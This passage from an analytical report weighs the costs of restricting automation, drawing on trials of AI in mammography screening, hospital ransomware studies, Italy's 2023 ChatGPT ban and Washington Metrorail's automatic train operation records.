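MASAI's figures put the extra work at about 0.92 readings per woman. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, used records from Norway's national programme to estimate the time per reading. The average was 41 seconds, which they rounded up to a minute to allow for work outside the timed period. The extra readings for 100,000 women would take about 1,530 hours at a minute each, or about 1,050 hours at 41 seconds each.

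Norway screens about 247,000 women a year. On the study's assumption of 180 seven-hour working days a year, a two-reader rule would require about three more full-time radiologists than MASAI's method. Norway's breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions, so a 44% cut in reading frees only about 4% of their radiologists' time. They spend most of their time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms and assessing those recalled after screening.

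Extra recalls can cancel the time saved on reading scans. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall. They calculate that if AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI on every scan. The effect was small in MASAI, where the AI-supported group had 83 more recalls and 65 more consensus meetings, at which two radiologists settle a difficult case. Using the Norwegian time estimates, these would take up roughly 100 of the 807 hours saved.

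A department with slack could easily spare 4% of its radiologists' time for second readings, but one already working at 97% of capacity would be overloaded. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines suggest letting AI choose which scans get one reader and which get two. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, said that many regions still can't offer screening to all women aged 45–49 and 70–74, partly for lack of staff. In those regions, a second reading for one woman may replace a first reading for another. At MASAI's rates, the work that goes into second readings for 100,000 women would be enough to read the scans of about 80,000 more, if the region also had the scanners and staff to examine them.

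The Italian guidelines still advise against simply replacing the second reader with AI, and some evidence supports caution about going further than MASAI did. In a Spanish study in Nature Medicine (2026), summarised by cancer.fr, no human read the scans that the AI rated low-risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 64% and cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by 15%, failing the study's non-inferiority test.

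Human review can also introduce errors. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 50,000 women from two British centres, with AI as the second reader and human reviewers settling disagreements. Accuracy was non-inferior to that of two human readers. The reviewers rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

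### Experiments with people, AI and both together

Looking beyond insulin and mammograms, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results are largely evidence about human sign-off.

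The study reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 would move an average performer to about the 69th percentile. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect on this second comparison.

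The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

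Most of those experiments used older, specialised AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer review by the same three researchers, which AI agents keep up to date and which covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. By October 2026 it had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

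The second figure is less secure because it comes from only 54 experiments, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without eight outliers. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also favours whichever side was lucky, whereas a manager has to choose in advance. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it are older than those in use. AI has improved quickly, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks, and the 2024 results suggest that a sign-off rule lowers accuracy on those tasks. The rule may still be wise, because these experiments measure average performance and a sign-off rule may exist to stop one terrible decision.

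Performance was better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the job than in those where both worked on the whole. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. The pattern fits MASAI, where the AI sorted the scans and radiologists concentrated their double reading on the riskiest 7%.

### Rare failures, staff shortages and slow change

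Because these trials assigned participants at random, they show more reliably than hospital records could that losing closed-loop control caused the rise in glucose and that AI support caused the extra cancer detection. But each trial tested only one task, one product and one group of people. Nearly all of MASAI's radiologists had more than five years' experience, and Brown's patients had all chosen to continue after an earlier trial of the same device.

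Trials of this size cannot measure tail risk. The closed-loop group had no severe lows in at most 13.5 person-years, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one per person every four and a half years. A software fault that corrupts a screening system's scores once in 20 years would have had only about an 8% chance of appearing during MASAI's 20 months of screening. The AI in MASAI failed to analyse 342 scans, but those failures were visible, and the scans went to standard double reading. If it had failed on every scan at once, the same fallback would have required about 80% more readings from the same radiologists. The diabetes trial came closer to that situation when one software problem left 50 people without automation.

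The trials also provide little evidence about overload, which the break-even condition depends on. Before each reading session in MASAI, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read. The same 16 people therefore did both kinds of reading, and the group without AI had as many radiologists as double reading needs. This made the comparison fair, but the results can't show how many cancers tired radiologists would miss if a new rule gave them 48,000 extra readings and no extra time. Measuring that would require randomising whole departments and leaving some short of staff, which few ethics committees would approve.

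Slow adaptation is just as hard to capture. In MASAI, AI support raised cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI, though chance could also explain the change. Adaptation can also lower detection. In colonoscopy, some doctors found fewer growths unaided after a period of working with AI. MASAI's radiologists kept in practice because random assignment regularly gave them scans to read without it.

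People outside trials get no such practice. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users of the closed-loop program and found that the typical user had it running 94% of the time, with no decline over a year. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in breast screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If they train fewer breast radiologists as a result, a two-reader rule would be much harder to staff in ten years than it would be today.

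## Natural experiments: hospital ransomware attacks and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Criminals regularly shut down hospitals' computers without warning, which researchers can't do themselves. Social scientists call such an event a natural experiment. Something outside the researchers' control takes a technology away from some people but not others, and the researchers compare the two groups much as they would in a trial. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because an attacker or a government chooses who loses the technology, and those people may differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded.

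A ransomware attack should also do more harm per day than a planned limit on AI, because a hospital can lose all its systems within hours, along with records that no AI restriction would touch, such as patients' allergy lists. A hospital that plans to limit its AI can warn staff, hire more of them and withdraw one function at a time. But the worst of an attack is usually over within weeks, too soon for staff to forget how to work without the systems or for managers to cut posts, so attacks provide little evidence about slower harms.

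### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

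The researchers studied patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because a hospital that turns ambulances away changes its mix of patients, which would skew a simple comparison of death rates before and after the attack. Patients in the hospital on any given day are sicker than average, since those with long stays are more likely to be there. To allow for this, the researchers measured how much more often these patients died than patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. They then measured the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack, and took the difference between the two gaps as the effect of the attack.

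They did this with two sets of control hospitals:

| Control hospitals | Average death rate in hospital | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state but a different region | 3.74% | 1.27 | 34% |
| Hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 38% |

The second comparison set, hospitals attacked later, matters because attackers may favour a certain type of hospital. In 2019, the attacked hospitals in the study were larger than the similar hospitals in the same state and already had a higher death rate (3.1% against 2.7%). Hospitals attacked later are presumably more like the attacked hospitals, and comparing against them gives nearly the same result.

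The increase is about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients already in the hospital when the attack began. The standard errors that Neprash and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients for the first comparison, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or well above it. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers the first estimate only to 1.15, but that estimate is no longer significant at the 5% level.

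Many ransomware attacks cause little or no disruption. In an earlier draft of the same study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay examined 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In 31 of these attacks, news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care. Deaths in those 31 rose by 1.3 to 1.9 per 100 patients, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 across all the attacks. The larger increase is consistent with the disruption itself causing deaths. Among Black patients, the increase was about 2.2 per 100.

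The draft also reports that deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise, which is a reason for caution. The draft's definition of that measure seems to include deaths in hospital, so some of the extra deaths may have been of people who would otherwise have died soon after going home. Alternatively, the longer window may add so many unrelated deaths that they hide a real effect.

### Lost records, lost images, handwritten orders and overload

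A 34% rise in deaths is the combined result of several losses, and a limit on AI would usually cause only some of them. An attack on the Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel in October 2021 shows what the losses are. The hospital has 546 beds and kept almost nothing on paper. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, list what staff did when every system locked at once:

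| What staff lost | What they did instead |
|---|---|
| Patient records | Wrote notes on paper, then used Word templates within two or three days; read past records on laptops connected to a national system |
| Laboratory results | Ran only critical tests, labelled tubes by hand and phoned the results to the wards |
| Blood types of returning patients | Gave as few transfusions as possible |
| Stored scans | Took fewer scans and photographed the images with smartphones |
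| Electronic orders | Wrote medical orders by hand |

Each loss can harm patients differently. Without records, a doctor may not know about an allergy or an earlier operation, and without images, a diagnosis comes late or not at all. Handwritten orders bring back copying errors and remove automatic warnings. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 reported harms, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts, and matched many of them to particular failures. For example, broken links to monitoring equipment led to fetal deaths, and failed radiotherapy machines interrupted cancer treatment. The patients most at risk were those who needed treatment within minutes or hours, such as people with strokes, and those who depended on digital systems and could decline quickly, such as people with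 diabetes. We can't tell from these reports how common each harm is, because nobody counted the patients who were unharmed.

In the US billing data in the draft by McGlave and colleagues, hospitals' outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44% in the first week, more than for any other type of service, and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. At Hillel Yaffe, activity recovered as the laboratory system returned about a week after the attack, stored scans in the second week and full records in the fourth. Abbou and colleagues credit the return of these systems with most of the recovery, though staff were also getting better at working without them.

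Overload is harder to isolate. Staffing at the US hospitals didn't change noticeably during an attack, while the number of patients fell by about a fifth, so load rose only where losing computers reduced what staff could do by more than a fifth. That happened in some places. During a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses at one hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 to ask for help with their patients.

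Hillel Yaffe's managers deliberately reduced the hospital's workload. They asked ambulance crews to take patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere, postponed every operation that could wait and put senior doctors in charge of deciding who needed tests or a bed. Over the following eight weeks, bed occupancy averaged 64%, compared with 83% in the same weeks of 2019, and surgeons performed 143 operations a week instead of 243. The numbers of births and heart catheterisations hardly changed. Abbou and colleagues measured activity but not harm, so they can't say whether the patients who went elsewhere or waited were worse off.

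Hospitals near those attacked provide the clearest evidence on the effect of load alone, because they took in diverted patients while their own computers still worked. According to the draft, they absorbed nearly all of the displaced emergency visits. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at these hospitals, estimating 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients for hospitals in the same region, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. The displaced patients were probably spread thinly over several hospitals, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of heavy overload. It does suggest that the loss of information harmed patients at the attacked hospitals more than the strain on the region did.

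### Two attacks with little measured harm

WannaCry, the best-known attack on hospitals, struck on 12 May 2017 and infected 34 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6% over the following week, and that these trusts cancelled 50% more outpatient appointments than the others. It reported no increase in mortality, which appears at first to contradict the American findings.

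That last finding covers only deaths in accident and emergency departments, whereas Neprash and colleagues studied patients on the wards. Emergency department deaths are also rare, at about 0.3 per trust per day, or roughly 70 a week across 34 trusts. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 fewer deaths per trust per day to 0.1 more, so it doesn't rule out an increase of a third. WannaCry was also milder than the American attacks. A researcher found a way to stop it spreading on the first evening, and admissions fell by only about a third as much. A longer disruption in Britain, the 2024 attack on the pathology provider Synnovis, had worse results. Straw and colleagues cite reports that it led to 170 incidents of patient harm, through cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death.

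A German case is closer to the pharmacy example because it concerns prescribing. On 7 July 2025, a cyberattack forced a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen to suspend electronic prescriptions. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 250 inpatients over two weekends of compulsory paper prescribing and the month that followed. It found two errors, both minor copying mistakes involving painkillers. Staff adapted quickly, and no patient's treatment was delayed.

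Two errors among 250 patients is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3% of patients. Eberlein and colleagues compare the result only with unpublished figures, and they don't give the number of prescriptions. Reviewing paper charts is also more likely to reveal a miscopied dose than a drug the doctor would have avoided with the full record on screen. Still, the case shows that a hospital can lose one automated function without serious consequences. Psychiatric patients probably need fewer urgent changes of medication than patients in intensive care, and the staff evidently still knew how to prescribe on paper.

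### Overload when the computers work

Other researchers have studied hospitals and clinics that became busier, or lost staff, with their technology intact. McGlave and colleagues summarise several of these studies, and the results are mixed:

- Gruber and Kleiner (2012) found a large increase in deaths and readmissions during nurses' strikes, which the two economists attributed to worse care.
- Hoe (2022) used unpredictable surges in emergency admissions and found that crowding made patients more likely to return to hospital unexpectedly.
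- Kovacs and Lagarde (2022) studied primary care in Senegal and found no evidence that quality fell when workload was unusually high.

The break-even model can accommodate all three. Strikes reduce staff while the patients are still there, so load rises sharply, and any replacements may not know the ward. The Senegalese clinics may have had enough spare capacity for their busy days.

Doctors' absences seem to matter less than nurses', at least in the cases researchers have examined. Deaths did not increase during strikes by junior doctors in England in 2016. Ghafur and colleagues say this may be because the study was too small to detect a change, or because hospitals move senior staff into urgent care during strikes. In the United States, hospitals treated heart patients less intensively while senior cardiologists were away at conferences, but deaths among those patients did not increase.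 Some of the work that staff skip under pressure may not have been helping patients much. Hillel Yaffe's managers acted on a similar assumption when they told doctors to drop unnecessary tests.

There is also some evidence that results depend on effort as well as workload. McGlave and colleagues cite a study in which fewer patients died in weeks when inspectors made unannounced visits, presumably because staff were more careful. The same staff, with the same equipment, could do better for a week, but nobody knows whether they could have kept it up for a year.

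### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Unlike the hospital attacks, which removed ordinary software, Italy's ban removed a modern AI system. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, blocked Italian users and restored access four weeks later, after answering the regulator's objections. Programmers were among the chatbot's early users, and many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that records every change to a project. Two teams of economists used those records to compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries.

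The most widely quoted result is that the ban halved Italian developers' output for two days. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a preprint posted while the ban was still in force. The paper studied over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Output here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to download. On a typical day, 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. During the first two working days of the ban, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries.

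The claim that output fell by half was a generous description of the data even in 2023. Releases are so rare that the estimate is very imprecise, and the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of the same people's activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

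Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their preprint with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, extended the sample to more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it. They also changed their preferred measure from releases to whether a user had done any productive work on a given day. On this measure, the ban had no significant overall effect.

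Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed fewer "issues", the reports of bugs and other small problems that make up much of a programmer's routine work. Their rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 2%.

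Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. If they are right, the ban prevented AI errors, as a restriction is supposed to, and the people who took the work back did it better. They also raise the possibility that the chatbot was a distraction.

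Some of these findings are less secure than others. The researchers tested many outcomes in several groups, which makes a few false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the improvement in accepted changes remained clearly significant, but the increase in beginners' output and the fall in closed issues did not reach the 5% level. The ban also began just before Easter, and beginners' output rose by 1.6 points in the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. That rise is not statistically significant, but it is close to the 1.9 points in 2023, so part of the apparent gain may be seasonal. Beginners' recorded working time also rose by about eight minutes a day from an average of 51, which suggests that some of the improvement came from extra effort.

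### A second team finds the opposite for beginners

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. During the ban, productivity in Italy was 6.4% lower than the comparison with France and Portugal predicted (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 10%). It was 15.2% lower among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%, but this result is only weakly significant.

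| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Time under the ban | 2 days for the main result | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
| Overall effect | Releases down about 50% | None significant | Down 6.4% |
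| Less experienced users | No clear pattern | More output, better quality | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues think the 2024 study missed the damage because it covered only a few days, but this is hard to accept because they found a larger drop in productivity in the first week of the ban (8.7%) than over the whole month. The choice of measure may matter more. A developer who saves five changes in a day instead of eight is less productive by one measure and equally productive by the other. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counting contributions and got results broadly similar to their earlier ones, so the choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement either. The teams also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner, and nobody has yet reconciled their findings.

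Four weeks after ChatGPT came back, the newest users in the larger study were still about 8% less productive than the comparison predicted. Bonabi and colleagues see this as lasting disruption. It could also mean that new Italian users were already becoming less active for some other reason, in which case the ban caused less than the full 15%.

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies. Work lost during one month without a four-month-old chatbot could hardly explain a drop that large, so investors must have feared a longer ban or stricter rules later, unless something else was lowering the same share prices.

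### How Italians got around the ban

People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point index. Searches declined over the next three days, which is consistent with people having found a VPN. Use of Tor "bridges", which hide a person's location and are difficult to block, was about 9% higher than expected that week.

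These figures cover all Italian internet users, and no one knows how many programmers kept using ChatGPT. If many did, the studies underestimate the effect on people who actually lost access. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference, because results for the first week, when fewer people would have set one up, were similar to those for the full month. But searches surged on the first working day, which weakens that argument.

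Developers could also have switched tools. GitHub Copilot, an AI program that completes code, stayed available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on other projects. They regard the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched, but switching would produce a difference in this direction. The two teams disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues are probably right.

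### From sudden loss to planned limits

The 34% rise in deaths would be a poor forecast of what would happen if a hospital stopped its AI from renewing prescriptions. The pharmacists would still have every record, scan and laboratory result, and would face only the extra manual work. The two closest cases, the German hospital and the neighbours of the attacked American hospitals, showed little measurable harm. The forecast becomes more relevant as AI takes over more of the work of finding and interpreting information. If doctors rely on it to summarise a patient's history or decide which scans are urgent, they might not get to the data in time after a ban, even though it would all still be there.

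Planning removes much of the remaining danger. Hillel Yaffe brought its systems back one at a time and checked the effect before increasing its activity. A hospital that wants to restrict AI can similarly withdraw one function at a time, watch waiting times and errors, and stop if they get worse. It can also reduce other work first, as Hillel Yaffe did with operations that could wait.

Most of these hospitals could send patients to neighbours whose systems worked. Under a national ban, the neighbours would be in the same position. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that if WannaCry had infected every trust in England, emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients in a week, but could not say where those people would have gone. The finding that neighbours coped is therefore reassuring about a restriction at one hospital, but much less so about one a regulator imposes on the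 whole country.

Italy's ban is a better guide to limits on general-purpose tools than to limits on a hospital's own system. A hospital can switch off software it controls, but people can look for ways around a government's block on a public website. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so the people who obey are likely to be those in organisations with strict rules, while others carry on unsupervised. Such a restriction displaces some work without removing the risk it was aimed at. None of the studies measured how much privacy the ban protected, so they cover only the downside in the break-even condition. They also measured code rather than harm, and slower programming does not necessarily lead to more harm.

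The Italian evidence is also dated. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was new, often wrong about code, and only an occasional aid for most of its users. Current models write far more code and make fewer elementary mistakes, so a ban today would probably shift much more work back to people, and beginners would benefit less from avoiding bad answers. The small and disputed effects in Italy are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a typical estimate of the harm a sudden ban would do now.

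Fallback skills may also be declining. The German staff switched to paper smoothly in 2025, but each year more clinicians will have trained without it, and deskilling could make a later switch much harder. Eberlein and colleagues recommend that staff routinely practise working manually. This practice takes time away from patients every month, and a hospital would have to start it well before it needed the skill.

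## Accident investigations and operating records from transport

The ransomware attacks and Italy's ban were over within weeks, but Washington's subway, Metrorail, ran without automatic driving for more than 15 years before bringing it back, and its operator and regulator counted errors along the way. Operating records like these cover millions of train stops or car journeys, which is enough to estimate how often common errors happen but not to measure rare disasters well. Nobody assigns trains or streets to people and machines at random, so differences in their error rates may have other causes. Accident investigations can explain how a single disaster happened, but not how often the same conditions did no harm.

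### What failed in 2009, and what Washington switched off

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the crash to the equipment that detects trains.

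Metrorail uses one system, train protection, to keep trains apart and another, train operation, to drive them. The track consists of many electrical circuits, and a train's wheels change the signal in whichever circuit they are on. Train protection equipment beside the line uses this change to locate each train and sends the one behind it a maximum speed, which drops to zero if the gap is too short. Train operation starts the train, keeps it below the maximum speed and stops it at the platform.

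At Fort Totten, a faulty circuit produced a signal that looked like the one from empty track, so the control system failed to detect a stopped train. The train behind it was running automatically. Its speed command had dropped to zero, but after about 39 seconds the command returned to 55 mph and the train accelerated. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. The same kind of fault had nearly caused two collisions in 2005. WMATA, the transit authority that runs Metrorail, introduced a better test for the circuits after those incidents, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it.

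After the crash, WMATA told its operators to drive every train by hand. Metrorail has three main modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Train protection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Computer, with an operator watching | On |
| Manual | Operator | On |
| Manual with protection cut out | Operator | Off |

WMATA switched its trains from automatic to manual driving, but manually driven trains get their maximum speed from the same track circuits that had failed. An operator driving the second train that afternoon would also have received a 55 mph command. The switch could have prevented the crash only if an operator who was already driving would have noticed the stopped train and braked sooner than one watching a computer drive. That is a fair reason for caution while the circuits are suspect, but a weaker one once they are repaired, and the restriction lasted until December 2024.

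Two earlier collisions involved failures in the driving itself. On a snowy night in January 1996, an automatic train ran past the platform at Shady Grove station and hit a parked train, killing its own operator. The NTSB blamed managers for requiring automatic driving in all weather and not letting staff use their own judgement. In November 2004, a train in manual mode collided with another train at Woodley Park. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report* found that the operator of the train in manual mode had failed to brake, probably because of reduced alertness, and that manual mode had no feature to stop a train from rolling back.

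### Red signals

A red-signal overrun happens when a train passes a stop signal without permission, which can put it in the path of another train. WMATA reviewed 88 overruns since 2011, according to METRO Magazine's *WMATA report on running red lights calls for capping speeds, brighter bulbs* (2016). The overruns were most frequent on Monday mornings and Friday afternoons. Tired or distracted operators might explain that, but so might the number of trains running at those times.

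Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024. When WMATA wanted to extend it to other lines the following April, it argued that the change had made trains safer. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) reported no red-signal overruns on the Red Line since the change and three on the lines that people still drove. The same presentation has figures for station overruns, in which a train goes past its stopping point at a platform:

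| 15 December 2024 to early April 2025 | Automatic (Red Line) | Manual (all lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Station stops | 674,249 | About 3.6 million |
| Red-signal overruns | 0 | 3 |
| Station overruns | 212 | 90 |
| Station overruns per 10,000 stops | 3.1 | About 0.25 |

The number of manual stops is an estimate based on WMATA's figure of 1.15 million stops a month across the system. The three red-signal overruns are weak evidence that automatic driving is safer, because automatic trains made only about 16% of the stops. Even if both kinds of driving were equally safe, there would be about a 60% chance that all three overruns happened on the manual lines.

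Most red-signal overruns also happen where Metrorail can't use automatic driving. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the system's independent regulator, examined the 42 overruns between January 2021 and spring 2025. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) sorts them as follows:

- 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards.
- 13 happened on the main line in conditions that rule out automatic driving, such as a signal failure or trains in both directions sharing one track.
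- 6 were overruns that automatic driving could have prevented.

Six red-signal overruns in a little over four years is about 1.4 a year. If that rate is typical, the 15 years of manual driving caused about 20 that automatic driving could have prevented.

Automatic driving reached the whole system on 15 June 2025. A year later, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported that no automatic train had passed a red signal. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because only 1.4 such events were expected and a year with none would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The system's design is a better reason to believe in the benefit. An automatic train can't move without a speed command, whereas an operator in manual mode can, with permission, move a train at up to 14 mph without one, which leaves room for misunderstandings about where to stop.

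Overruns by manually driven trains have continued. WMSC's *W-0429* (2026) counts 11 in 2025, seven of them in yards, and nine in the first few months of 2026. In the case it investigates, an operator leaving Dulles rail yard in September 2025 braked too gently and stopped about four feet past a red signal. Operators may be losing some skill because they now drive by hand less often, but this one overrun isn't enough evidence to establish that.

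WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) reports six red-signal overruns in the first 98 days of 2026, compared with 12 in all of 2025. At the 2025 rate, about three would be expected in 98 days, and chance alone would produce six or more about 11% of the time. This evidence is too weak to support WMSC's claim that overruns became significantly more frequent.

The inspection is more useful as a record of what people do when a safety system fails during service. One night in February 2026, four trains in a row lost their speed commands at Capitol South station within about half an hour, and the controller allowed each operator to switch off train protection. Under Metrorail's rules, passengers must then get off and the train must not exceed 15 mph unless the controller authorises a higher speed. The controller gave both instructions to the first train but neither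 to the next three. Two days later, a train with its protection switched off passed a red signal near West Falls Church, partly because the operator was not keeping to the restricted speed.

### Missed platforms

According to WMATA's figures, automatic trains overran stations about 12 times as often per stop as manual trains. The WMSC (2025) reported 217 automatic overruns and 21 manual ones up to 8 April, though its manual figure probably covers only the Red Line.

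A train that overruns a platform can hit people working on the track just beyond it, or leave passengers unable to get out in an emergency. Sometimes the only result is that the train skips the station and passengers have to travel back. About 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025). The 1996 death at Shady Grove happened after a train ran past a platform. WMATA replied that only three stops in 10,000 went wrong, that other transit agencies don't treat overruns as safety events, and that the rules protecting track workers don't depend on who is driving.

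Human error caused some of the overruns. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) identifies two buttons that operators had used at the wrong moment, one that stops automatic driving and one that cancels the next station stop. Some operators pressed the cancel button by mistake, and the train didn't stop at the station. WMATA first told operators not to touch that button and later began disabling it. Equipment faults caused other overruns. At Judiciary Square, which had 46 overruns, trains of one series detected position markers that weren't there. The WMSC's Paul Smith described the stopping system as "very much antiquated technology", according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025).

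In April 2025, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) refused to let the transit operator, WMATA, extend automatic driving. Before approving the Green and Yellow lines, it wanted a standard process for reviewing overruns, a schedule for updating software and disabling the cancel button, and extra protection for people working near platforms. It approved those two lines on 20 May and the remaining three on 12 June, according to its minutes (WMSC, 2025).

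This second restriction added much less risk than the first. WMATA had planned to start on the Green Line on 13 April but started 40 days later, on 23 May. At the system-wide rate of 1.4 preventable red-signal overruns a year, a delay of that length on two lines would be expected to cause well under 0.2 overruns. The delay also gave WMATA time to act on what it had learned. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* reported 25 station overruns in the first ten days on the Green and Yellow lines, compared with 40 on the Red Line, though *Trains* put the Red Line figure at 35.

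The WMSC (2026) says that overruns increased again when the Blue, Orange and Silver lines became automatic. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) counts 538 between January and late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators drove most trains. By June 2026, WMATA was reporting an average of 7.5 a day, about 20 times the 2024 rate, although it listed that figure under reliability rather than safety and may have counted overruns differently.

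Compared with manual driving, automatic driving might prevent 1.4 red-signal overruns a year but add roughly 2,600 station overruns. It is therefore safer overall only if the average red-signal overrun does nearly 2,000 times as much harm as the average station overrun. That is possible because a collision can kill dozens of people, while most station overruns hurt nobody. But none of these records measures the average harm of either, so we can't tell from Metrorail's counts which way of driving is safer.

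WMATA also had reasons other than safety. It reports that automatic driving shortened the average trip from 25 minutes to 23.5 and reduced operating costs from $13.25 to $12.38 a mile. Operators remain in the cab, so these savings didn't come from removing them. Manual driving had given operators more to do, but it hadn't required WMATA to add a person to each train, whereas banning a hospital's AI might require the hospital to find more staff. Metrorail is therefore a poor case for studying overload, though it is useful for studying human and machine errors.

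### One controller, two jobs

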